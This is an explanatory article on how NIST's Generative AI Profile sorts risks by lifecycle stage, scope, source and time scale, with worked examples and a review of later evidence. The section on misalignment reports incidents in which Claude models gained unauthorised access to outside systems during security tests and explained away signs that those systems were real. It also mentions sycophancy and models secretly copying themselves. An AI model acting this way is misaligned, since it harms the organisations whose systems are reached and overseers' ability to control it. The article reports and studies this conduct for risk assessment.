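# How NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) sorts risks: lifecycle stage, scope, source and time scale

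## What the Generative AI Profile is and where its risk dimensions appear

The Generative AI Profile is a voluntary United States government guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content. NIST published it in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It supplements an earlier framework with almost the same title, the AI RMF of January 2023. About ten of the Profile's pages describe risks, and about thirty-five more list actions an organisation might take against them. The four dimensions for sorting risks take up about half a page near the front, so readers have to do most of the work of applying them.

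### NIST and its framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It mainly works on measurement and standards, such as calibrating instruments, selling reference materials to laboratories and keeping a national database of software vulnerabilities. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice on AI.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to offer organisations a resource for managing AI risk. In response, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. Developing it took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to the overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

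The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibility, and Map covers working out the setting a system will run in and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers choosing which to treat first and how. NIST applies Govern to every stage of an organisation's risk management, and the other three to particular systems at particular stages of their lifecycle. Sorting a risk by the Profile's dimensions is mostly Map work, since it comes before measurement.

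NIST wrote the AI RMF for every sector and every use, so the same text applies to a bank's credit model and a hospital's scheduling software. A profile adapts that general text to one setting, application or technology. Some profiles concern a sector, such as the one on critical infrastructure for which NIST released a concept note in April 2026. The Generative AI Profile is cross-sectoral, meaning it covers activities common to many sectors. NIST's examples are the use of large language models, cloud services and acquisition. A cross-sectoral profile makes sense for generative AI because the same model may draft a lawyer's letters and answer a bank's customers. But the Profile cannot supply the facts of a particular use, so anyone classifying a risk has to add them.

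### From executive order to final text

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published a request for information that December and also drew on its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open body that met online. Gabby Miller (2024) reported in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* that the group had more than 2,500 volunteer technical experts.

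NIST limited the group to four considerations: governance, content provenance (where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions in Section 3 of the Profile mainly address those four, so a risk can have a full description in Section 2 but few suggested actions in Section 3. Energy use is a likely example, since none of the four considerations is about it. A short list of actions doesn't necessarily mean that NIST considers a risk small.

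The draft appeared on 29 April 2024, six months after the order, together with drafts on secure software development, synthetic content and international standards. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that the four drafts did not aim to be comprehensive. Toner saw their value partly in a shared vocabulary and set of concepts, which fairly describes what Section 2 of the Profile offers.

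In a Federal Register notice of 7 May, NIST (2024) gave the public until 2 June to comment on the Profile. NIST lists 82 submissions, four of which arrived after the deadline. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon commented, but Google and Anthropic are not on the list. Submissions also came from Lockheed Martin, Kaiser Permanente, the American Bankers Association, record companies, music publishers, fair-housing groups, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states. Several organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI commented too, including METR, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

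Two differences between the draft and the final text matter for classification. The first is which models the Profile covers. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described the draft as focused on "generative dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and reuse in many applications. The executive order's definition of the dual-use kind also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the final text, NIST refers to "generative foundation models" and mentions the dual-use kind only as a subcategory. A model with seven billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop, would be too small to meet the draft's size condition, but the final text has no such condition for generative foundation models.

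The draft and final versions also differ in the names of the risks. The draft already had twelve risks and more than 400 possible actions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. (Miller's article refers to ten categories but lists all twelve, some of them combined.) The draft's "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" in the final list, and "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" became "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", so hateful speech is now grouped with violent content. A footnote in the final text still uses the old name for the first of these, and the heading of the subsection on bias has "and" where the list has "or". Anyone comparing two risk registers should check where each one puts toxic speech, then treat these variants as the same entries.

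NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the final text on 25 July 2024, and NIST released it the next day, less than eight weeks after comments closed.

### The Profile's standing in late 2026

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This ended the instruction to NIST but did not withdraw the Profile, which was never binding. NIST's publications catalogue credits the Profile to Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024). The entry shows an update on 8 April 2026 and still describes the 2024 text, including its reference to the order.

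The underlying framework, the AI RMF, is less settled. NIST promised from the start to treat it as a living document and to review it formally no later than 2028, and NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* now notes that version 1.0 "is being revised". NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online introduction to the framework, also mentions that in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

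That instruction mentions only the AI RMF, but it would affect the Profile more. The definition of Information Integrity, one of the Profile's twelve risks, includes misinformation. The subsection on Environmental Impacts discusses carbon emissions, and the one on bias discusses race, gender and disability. If NIST applied the instruction to a new edition of the Profile, it would probably have to rewrite that definition and both subsections.

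No such edition had appeared by early December 2026, so anyone classifying a risk today works from the July 2024 text and would do well to note that date beside the classification. NIST has meanwhile begun to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI in general. Its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), has carried that title since at least 30 September 2026 but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems, a subject on which the Profile cites an earlier NIST taxonomy.

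### The order of Section 2

Section 2, "Overview of Risks Unique to or Exacerbated by GAI" (generative AI), begins with the AI RMF's definition of risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the seriousness of its consequences. NIST adapted the wording from ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that allows for good consequences as well as bad ones. For bad consequences, risk depends on the size of the harm and its likelihood.

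NIST does not say which function to use. Many organisations multiply the probability of a loss by its size. By that method, a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million equals a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million, since each is an expected loss of $10,000. A firm that could not survive the larger loss would be right to treat the second risk as worse, and the definition permits that too. The AI RMF also leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, or how much risk it will bear to reach its goals.

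After defining risk, NIST states that generative AI can worsen existing AI risks and create new ones. It then says that generative AI risks "can vary along many dimensions" and names four: the stage of the AI lifecycle, the scope, the source of the risk and the time scale. The word "many" leaves room for others. Likelihood and severity are not among the four, although NIST has just defined risk in terms of them. Placing a risk on all four dimensions shows what kind of risk it is and where to look for it, but not how large it is.

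The next paragraph explains why two people may place the same named risk differently and both be right. Whether a risk is present, and where it falls on the dimensions, depends on the model, system or use in hand. NIST lists some characteristics that shift it:

- the architecture of the model or system
- the training mechanisms and software libraries
- the types of data in training or fine-tuning
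- the level of access to the model, including whether its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are available
- the application or use case

The last two characteristics can affect where a risk arises. A company that offers a model only through its own website can change a filter for every user overnight. Once it has published the weights, other people can run their own copies, which a change on the website does not affect. The risk has the same name, but much of it now arises in places that the developer does not control. NIST adds that organisations may tailor their measurements to such characteristics, and that measures against a risk in one model may differ from those against a risk across a whole society.

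NIST says that some generative AI risks are still unknown, and that others are known but hard to estimate because the people involved, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely. Estimation is also harder because developers do not disclose their training data and because of what NIST calls the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". For these reasons, the Profile covers only risks that had some empirical evidence at the time of writing, and it sets aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

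NIST does not keep strictly to that rule. The subsection on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with what generative AI may make possible "in the future". NIST reports studies in which language models gave little more help than an ordinary search engine, and it acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so a current assessment needs current tests. The exclusion of speculative risks also needs rechecking, because a risk that lacked evidence in July 2024 may have plenty of evidence now.

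Only after all this does the list of twelve risks begin:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination.
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content: threats, incitement and hate speech, as well as encouragement to self-harm or crime.
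4. Data Privacy: leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data.
5. Environmental Impacts: damage from the heavy use of computing power in training and running models.
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization: stronger prejudice, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. Human-AI Configuration: bad fits between person and system, from over-reliance and emotional attachment to needless distrust.
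8. Information Integrity: easier production of content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information Security: help for hackers, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual Property: unauthorised copying of protected works, plagiarism and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content: synthetic sexual images of children, intimate images of adults without their consent, and similar material.
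12. Value Chain and Component Integration: data, models or software from third parties whose origin or quality the downstream user cannot check.

The risks are listed alphabetically, so a risk's number doesn't indicate its importance. NIST explains that each label refers to the outcome, object or source of the risk. For example, Data Privacy is named for what is harmed, and Confabulation for what a model does. An incident can fall under both, such as when a model invents a criminal record for a real person.

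The Profile's risk categories also fit its definition of risk only loosely, though NIST does not mention this. The definition at the start of the section ties a risk to an event with a probability and a consequence. "Data Privacy" is a heading for many different events, so it has no probability of its own. For example, a chatbot might recite a patient's address from its training data, or an employee might paste a customer file into a public tool. These two events differ in source and probably in lifecycle stage, so each has to be classified separately.

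Twelve subsections follow, one for each risk, with examples and references to research. Each ends with a line linking the risk to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "Safe" or "Privacy Enhanced", without placing the risk on the four dimensions.

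## Deciding whether a risk is "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI

Before placing a risk on the four dimensions, an assessor has to decide whether it belongs in a generative AI assessment. According to the heading of Section 2, the risk must be "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. Many risks to a customer-service chatbot don't meet this condition. For example, a flood at the data centre would take the payroll system offline as well as the chatbot.

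### What generative AI is compared with

NIST arrives at this condition by comparing AI with traditional software, and then generative AI with AI. AI risks "can differ from or intensify traditional software risks", and generative AI can worsen the risks of AI or create risks of its own.

An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* compares AI with ordinary software and lists fourteen ways in which AI risks are "new or increased". For example, training data can go out of date, and failures of large pre-trained models are hard to predict. NIST also admits in the appendix that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI". It describes those risks in the Profile rather than in the appendix.

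Since the Profile supplements the AI RMF, it needs to cover only what generative AI adds. NIST notes at the start of Section 3 that the activities in the AI RMF and its Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, are "already applicable" to generative AI. A risk that is neither unique to generative AI nor exacerbated by it still needs managing, but it can stay in the organisation's ordinary AI or IT risk register.

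NIST words the condition in two ways. In the introduction, it refers to risks "novel to or exacerbated by the use of GAI", but just before the list of twelve risks it writes "unique to" and "the development and use of GAI". Read strictly, "use" would exclude the electricity a developer consumes in training a model. NIST includes training in its definition of Environmental Impacts, so "development and use" is the better reading. "Novel" is also a little weaker than "unique", since a risk can first appear with generative AI and later spread to other technology. NIST probably intended no distinction, because the same twelve risks follow either way.

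NIST never says which of the twelve risks are unique to generative AI and which are exacerbated by it, but the definitions give some hints. Six of them, including those for Information Security and Intellectual Property, begin with "eased" or "lowered". Those words make sense only if the harm was already possible and generative AI has made it easier.

### Turning the phrase into a test

An assessor can use the phrase as a test by identifying the baseline and the mechanism that makes the risk worse, then looking for evidence that the mechanism operates. NIST doesn't set out these steps, but its subsections contain material for them. The mechanisms it describes include lower cost or effort, greater scale, more realistic output and the reuse of a few models by many organisations.

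Before generative AI, people could already use photo-editing software to fake intimate images of real adults without their consent, and that is the baseline for comparison. Generative AI makes these images easier to produce and can make them highly realistic. As evidence, NIST reports that tools for making them have moved from niche internet forums to "mainstream, automated, and scaled online businesses".

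Evidence that a harm is large doesn't necessarily show that generative AI has made it worse. In the subsection on environmental impacts, NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco. Without a figure for other AI, that estimate doesn't show whether generative AI exacerbates the harm. NIST also cites a study in which generative tasks, such as summarising text, used more energy than non-generative tasks, such as classifying it. That comparison is more useful for deciding whether generative AI exacerbates the risk.

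NIST makes its fullest argument for exacerbation in the subsection on value chains. Suppliers of data, models and software already pose risks for traditional AI and some other digital technologies. NIST gives three reasons why generative AI increases these risks: the training data may be too large for people to vet, foundation models are so hard to train that many developers reuse a few of them, and organisations may build generative AI into many other devices and services.

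An insurer might buy a model that sorts claims into "pay" and "investigate". The supplier could have had staff check a good sample of the past claims used to train it. If the insurer instead builds a claims assistant on a foundation model, nobody has read all the training data, and rival insurers may depend on the same model. The assistant may also have access to email and payment systems, so a fault in the model could spread further.

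The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker. NIST cites labelling errors in test datasets that developers commonly use to compare models, but this problem affects machine learning in general, not just generative AI. An assessor still has to check whether NIST's three reasons apply to the particular system. For example, a firm that trains a small model on its own manuals can read the training data, so that model may carry no more supplier risk than the firm's other AI systems.

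Confabulation is a good candidate for a risk "unique to" generative AI. NIST explains it as a natural result of how generative models work, because they produce output that is statistically like their training data, for instance by predicting the next word, and a likely sentence can be false. A model can therefore invent a court case with a plausible name and citation. A search engine can return a false page, but only one that someone else wrote, and a spam filter can be wrong only by choosing the wrong label.

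The more broadly confabulation is described, the weaker the case that it is unique to generative AI. If it means any software presenting wrong output with apparent confidence, then a satnav that directs a driver down a closed road poses the same risk, and generative AI only exacerbates it. Confabulation belongs in the assessment whether it is unique or exacerbated. The distinction matters more for choosing controls, because an organisation may be able to strengthen an existing control for an exacerbated risk but have nothing in place for a unique one.

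### Disagreements about the baseline

In a footnote to its definition of bias, NIST says that the idea of harm "presumes some baseline scenario" that the harmful factor makes worse. The right baseline is hard to establish when the possible harm is a disparity between groups, so people may disagree about whether the disparity is a harm. NIST therefore uses examples it considers unambiguous, in which someone is worse off than "in the absence of any AI system".

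A benefits office's chatbot might answer 95% of questions correctly in English but only 75% in Somali. If the office previously offered no help in Somali, the chatbot would leave Somali speakers better off, though still worse served than English speakers. Some people would call that a harm and others a partial improvement. If the office had replaced a good interpreter with the chatbot, Somali speakers would be worse off by NIST's standard too. NIST also warns of a less obvious case, in which people wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone, leaving the poorly served group worse off than without it.

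The baseline for harm in NIST's footnote is a world with no AI, while the baseline for "exacerbated" is existing AI, so the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the office had been using an older translation program that got 85% of the Somali answers right. The chatbot is worse than that program but may still be better than nothing. Generative AI has then exacerbated the risk by the comparison in Section 2, but there may be no unambiguous harm by the footnote's standard.

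An assessor who records only "bias: exacerbated" hides this choice. Colleagues can check an entry such as "less accurate in Somali than the program it replaced."

### Misalignment and the evidence rule

A risk can pass this test and still fall outside the Profile, because NIST left out risks that lacked empirical evidence in 2024. NIST explains that unknown risks are hard to scope or evaluate while the future scale, complexity and capabilities of generative AI are uncertain. It expected to add risks in later editions as evidence appeared.

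The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a proposal that fitted poorly with this limit. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), it asked for a separate category for misalignment, meaning risks from an AI system whose objectives, actions or behaviour don't match human values, intentions or expectations. The draft Profile had mentioned misaligned goals under Human-AI Configuration. MIRI argued that misaligned goals needed their own measurements and precautions, and that misalignment could cause harm without the system interacting with a person. The final list has no misalignment category, and the definition of Human-AI Configuration no longer mentions misaligned goals.

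MIRI conceded that these risks "may seem speculative" and that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make the risks serious. But it also gave sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, as an example from existing models. The proposed category therefore combined behaviour already present in 2024 with possible future events, such as models secretly copying themselves elsewhere. NIST's rule is a good reason to leave out secret copying, but not sycophancy.

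There is now much stronger evidence of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

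To test this, Anthropic reran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration made the incidents possible, but this result suggests it was not the only cause.

The evidence also has limits. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has given the evaluation organisation METR access for an independent investigation.

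Reckless pursuit of a task would now meet NIST's evidence rule, but a model secretly copying itself to escape control would need separate evidence. The incidents also support MIRI's view of where misalignment belongs. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run with no human involved in the exchange, so what happened fits poorly under Human-AI Configuration. Information Security covers the damage, but its definition is mainly about helping attackers and exposing AI systems to attack. An organisation that deploys AI agents would do better to add its own entry for misaligned behaviour, which it can do because the guide is voluntary.

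### Biological weapons and later evidence

NIST applied its evidence rule more generously to CBRN weapons. In the studies it cited, generative AI had barely worsened the risk compared with web search. NIST added that making such weapons would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure. How much generative AI adds to the risk would depend on which of these barriers holds attackers back.

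The draft called this category "CBRN Information". In its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, submitted in June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security criticised the name as both too broad and too narrow. It could include general facts about a naturally occurring germ, which add little danger, but leave out a model that tutors a novice through practical work or directs automated laboratory equipment. The Center asked NIST to refer to capabilities instead, to separate the four kinds of weapon, or to do both. NIST changed the name to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" but kept the four kinds together.

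The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also interpreted the early studies differently. In one by OpenAI, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of accuracy, although the differences were not statistically significant. The studies were small, and none had measured what a language model could add when combined with specialised biological design tools. The center therefore objected to considering only current capabilities, particularly for models with published weights, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already hold.

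In a much larger test since then, Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the full workflow, which is not a significant difference. Only about four people with AI and five without it finished, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Active Site also reports a positive but not statistically significant trend on the smaller parts of the work.

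The result was surprising because models had done well in written tests. One of the trial's researchers notes in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI does help novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts.

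The gap may exist because written advice can't replace practical skill, or because the advice was bad. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial's result may already be out of date. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns biosecurity professionals against relying too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory, which directly challenges the reassurance NIST took from the need for expertise. But better advice doesn't guarantee that a novice can complete an experiment, and only another laboratory trial could show how much newer models help.

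Official and company assessments are similarly mixed. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report, states that several companies strengthened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models gave such help. According to Inside Privacy, the same report describes substantial uncertainty about the increase in real-world risk. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute more recently found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled with design work from start to finish.

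There is also evidence of worrying use outside experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes biological misuse as one of seven areas of harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". The scientists' training matters for the choice of baseline, because they started with skills that the novices in the trials lacked. The case doesn't show how much Claude helped them compared with a search engine.

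An assessor today could reasonably record biological misuse as exacerbated for computer-based work, compared with web search, and as unsettled for laboratory work. The trials did not test chemical, radiological or nuclear tasks, so those need their own evidence. This is a good practical reason to give each kind of weapon a separate entry, as the Johns Hopkins proposal suggests, even though NIST did not.

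## Placing a risk by lifecycle stage, scope, source and time scale

Once an assessor has decided that a risk belongs in a generative AI assessment, they can place it on the four dimensions. NIST gives no procedure for choosing a position, so assessors need their own questions. They also need to allow more than one answer per dimension. NIST writes that risks can arise in design, development, deployment, operation "and/or" decommissioning, and a risk can have more than one position on the other dimensions too.

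### Lifecycle stage

Section 2 of the Profile doesn't define the five stages, but their ordinary meanings work well enough. Design is deciding what to build, and development includes training and testing. Deployment puts the system into a particular setting, operation is its everyday use, and decommissioning is its retirement.

Decommissioning also carries risks, though it is easy to forget. A hospital that cancels a chatbot contract may leave patients' conversations on the supplier's servers, and closing a companion app can distress users who have become attached to it. TLDR Responsible AI's *NIST AI 600 1 GAI Risk Management Framework*, an online summary of the Profile, lists only the other four stages.

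The assessor should record the stage at which the weakness entered, but a common mistake is to record only the stage at which somebody noticed the harm. NIST's wording does little to prevent this, because the Profile uses "arise" both for the stage where a risk begins and for the moment when it affects someone. It traces confabulation to the way generative models work, which suggests the design stage. In the next paragraph, it says that risks from confabulation "may arise when users believe false content", which suggests operation.

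Harm can occur long after its cause. An attacker might tamper with training data during development, and customers might not be harmed until years later. Harm can also occur at the same time as its cause. NIST treats training on personal data as a risk to privacy principles such as consent, so the harm can occur during development. If the model later outputs somebody's address, a further harm occurs in operation.

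Other guides separate these times more clearly. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security revised in January 2025, charts when each risk can occur and when each countermeasure must be taken. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) add the stage at which each risk can be identified. They want the people who know a component best to assess it while they still have the relevant information.

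An assessor using the Profile can borrow from both by recording the lifecycle stages where a risk arises, where testers could detect it and where it does harm. For confabulation, these would usually be design, development and operation.

### Scope

NIST distinguishes three levels of scope. A risk may exist at the level of an individual model or system, an application (a specific use case), or the ecosystem, meaning "beyond a single system or organizational context".

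To decide a risk's scope, an assessor can ask how much they would have to examine to find it. Test prompts may be enough to show that a model produces hate speech. But to judge whether false summaries matter, the assessor also needs to know how people use them. Piorkowski and colleagues compare summarising a film review for personal use with summarising a legal contract. The model's error rate might be the same, but mistakes about the contract are much more serious. For an ecosystem risk, the assessor also needs information about other organisations.

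TLDR Responsible AI omits the application level when it gives the scope as "individual model, system level, ecosystem level". The omission is easy to miss because the summary still has three entries, having split models and systems, which NIST puts on the same level. An assessor who relied on it would have no level for the contract.

An ecosystem risk extends beyond a single system or organization, regardless of how many people it affects. If a prompt gets round the safety limits of a chatbot with 100 million users, the weakness is still in one system. Ten employers in one town could create an ecosystem risk by all buying the same recruitment software.

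### Algorithmic monoculture

NIST's examples of ecosystem risks include effects on labour markets, creative economies and access to opportunity. Another is "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same errors.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is one in ten billion (0.1<sup>10</sup>). If they all use the same model and it makes identical decisions for each employer, the probability is one in ten.

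If 1,000 qualified applicants each apply to all ten employers, both arrangements produce about 1,000 wrongful rejections. When employers decide independently, about 65% of applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, and practically nobody is rejected by all ten. With the shared model, about 100 people receive all the wrongful rejections and get no interview anywhere. A test of the model, or an audit of any one employer, would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

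*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure that does distinguish them. The measure divides the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means no excess. In the invented example, the shared model would score 0.1 divided by 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one billion.

The researchers used this measure to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. They trained simple models on credit and census data, using either the same records or separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally had more failures in common, although their error rates were nearly identical. In the census data, the effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

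Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of faces, systems built on the foundation model CLIP had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Adding a simple classifier to an unchanged foundation model produced more shared failures than retraining its weights. An assessor therefore can't assume two firms' systems will make identical errors just because both are built on the same model.

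Buying different models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

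Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% figure is not a rate of wrongful rejection.

The results were less one-sided when each employer could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. With a single shared model, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because the same people received several offers. But the best-qualified applicants were less likely to find a job, which also hurt employers.

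More recent work connects this ecosystem risk with one stage of development, post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how a model responds. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models before and after post-training. Each model repeatedly chose between two synthetic applicants for a job. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

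Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers would probably welcome. But bias against older applicants also grew. After post-training, their average exclusion rate was 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger applicants. The models were fairly small and the applicants were not real, so these figures don't show how many people employers exclude in practice, but they support the researchers' conclusion that auditing each model in isolation is not enough.

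A monoculture can do damage even without a shock, although NIST's footnote on monocultures mentions correlated failures "like unexpected shocks". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which the footnote links to, shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each organisation alone. An employer might correctly find that a model outperforms its own recruiters and still contribute to this risk by adopting it.

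### Source of risk

A risk may come from the model's design, training or operation, sometimes through its inputs or outputs. NIST adds that many risks come from human behaviour, including misuse and unsafe repurposing ("adversarial or not"), and that others come from interactions between people and the system.

"Human behaviour" as a source of risk includes well-meant actions, though readers often take it to mean malice. A nurse who uses a letter-drafting tool to calculate a dose intends no harm but is still repurposing the tool unsafely. TLDR Responsible AI's list of sources includes human behaviour but omits human-AI interaction, so it has no obvious place for a user who trusts a system too much.

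One way to find a risk's source is to ask which single change would reduce the risk if everything else stayed the same. If several changes would each reduce it, the risk probably has several sources.

In another invented example, a hospital uses a model to summarise 10,000 patient records a month, and 0.5% of the summaries, or 50, are materially wrong. If clinicians catch 80% of the errors, 10 go uncaught. If they catch only 50%, 25 go uncaught with the same model. The 15 additional uncaught errors depend on how clinicians use the system, so the source is partly human.

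Even careful clinicians would find it hard to stay alert when only about one in 200 summaries has a material error. NIST also warns that people may over-rely on generative AI as it becomes more reliable. If a better model reduced the hospital's error rate to 0.3% but clinicians then caught only 60% of errors, 12 of the 30 errors would get through, compared with 10 under the more careful checks on the older model.

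The choice of model still matters, because models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, includes a "hallucination rate". At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for accuracy on the same test.

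Those two results are compatible because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial or declined. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, but only 20% of its responses are wrong.

Other tests can give very different figures for the same model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%.

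The hospital can't substitute any of these figures for its 0.5%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. But a model that summarises a patient's record is given the facts, and its worst error may be to leave one out. The hospital would need clinicians to compare a sample of summaries with the original records. A sample of 200 would be too small, since at an error rate of 0.5%, more than a third of such samples would contain no errors.

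### Time scale

NIST says risks may materialise "abruptly or across extended periods". Its examples are deepfakes (highly realistic synthetic images, video or audio) and disinformation (false or misleading content spread deliberately).

The assessor should ask both how soon the harm begins and how long it lasts. NIST's definition is mainly about when a risk materialises, but its deepfake example also covers duration, since the emotional harm may be "immediate (and/or prolonged)". A fake intimate image could distress its subject on the day it appears and endanger them physically if strangers come looking for them. NIST also lists substance abuse and suicidal thoughts among the possible later consequences, so "abrupt" and "extended" would both be correct time scales for this risk.

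NIST's example of a long-term risk from disinformation is its effect on public trust in institutions. But disinformation can also do harm quickly. The Profile also mentions a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and caused a brief fall in the stock market. A single time scale therefore doesn't fit the whole Information Integrity category.

An "extended" risk can still be severe. A slow loss of trust could do more damage than a brief fall in share prices, and it is harder to measure. A test before release can't detect it, and the effect of generative AI would be hard to separate from other causes of distrust, even with surveys repeated over several years.

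### How the system and its use move a risk

Here is one way to place the two invented cases and NIST's two examples, event by event:

| Event | Arises in | Does harm in | Scope | Source | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false summary misleads a clinician | Design | Operation | Application | Model; human-AI interaction | Abrupt or extended |
| Ten employers reject the same qualified applicant | Development; deployment | Operation | Ecosystem | Model training; employers' choice of the same model | Extended |
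| Someone spreads a fake intimate image | Development; operation | Operation | Model or system; application | Model capability; human abuse | Abrupt and extended |
| Disinformation reduces trust in institutions | Operation | Operation | Ecosystem | Human behaviour | Extended |

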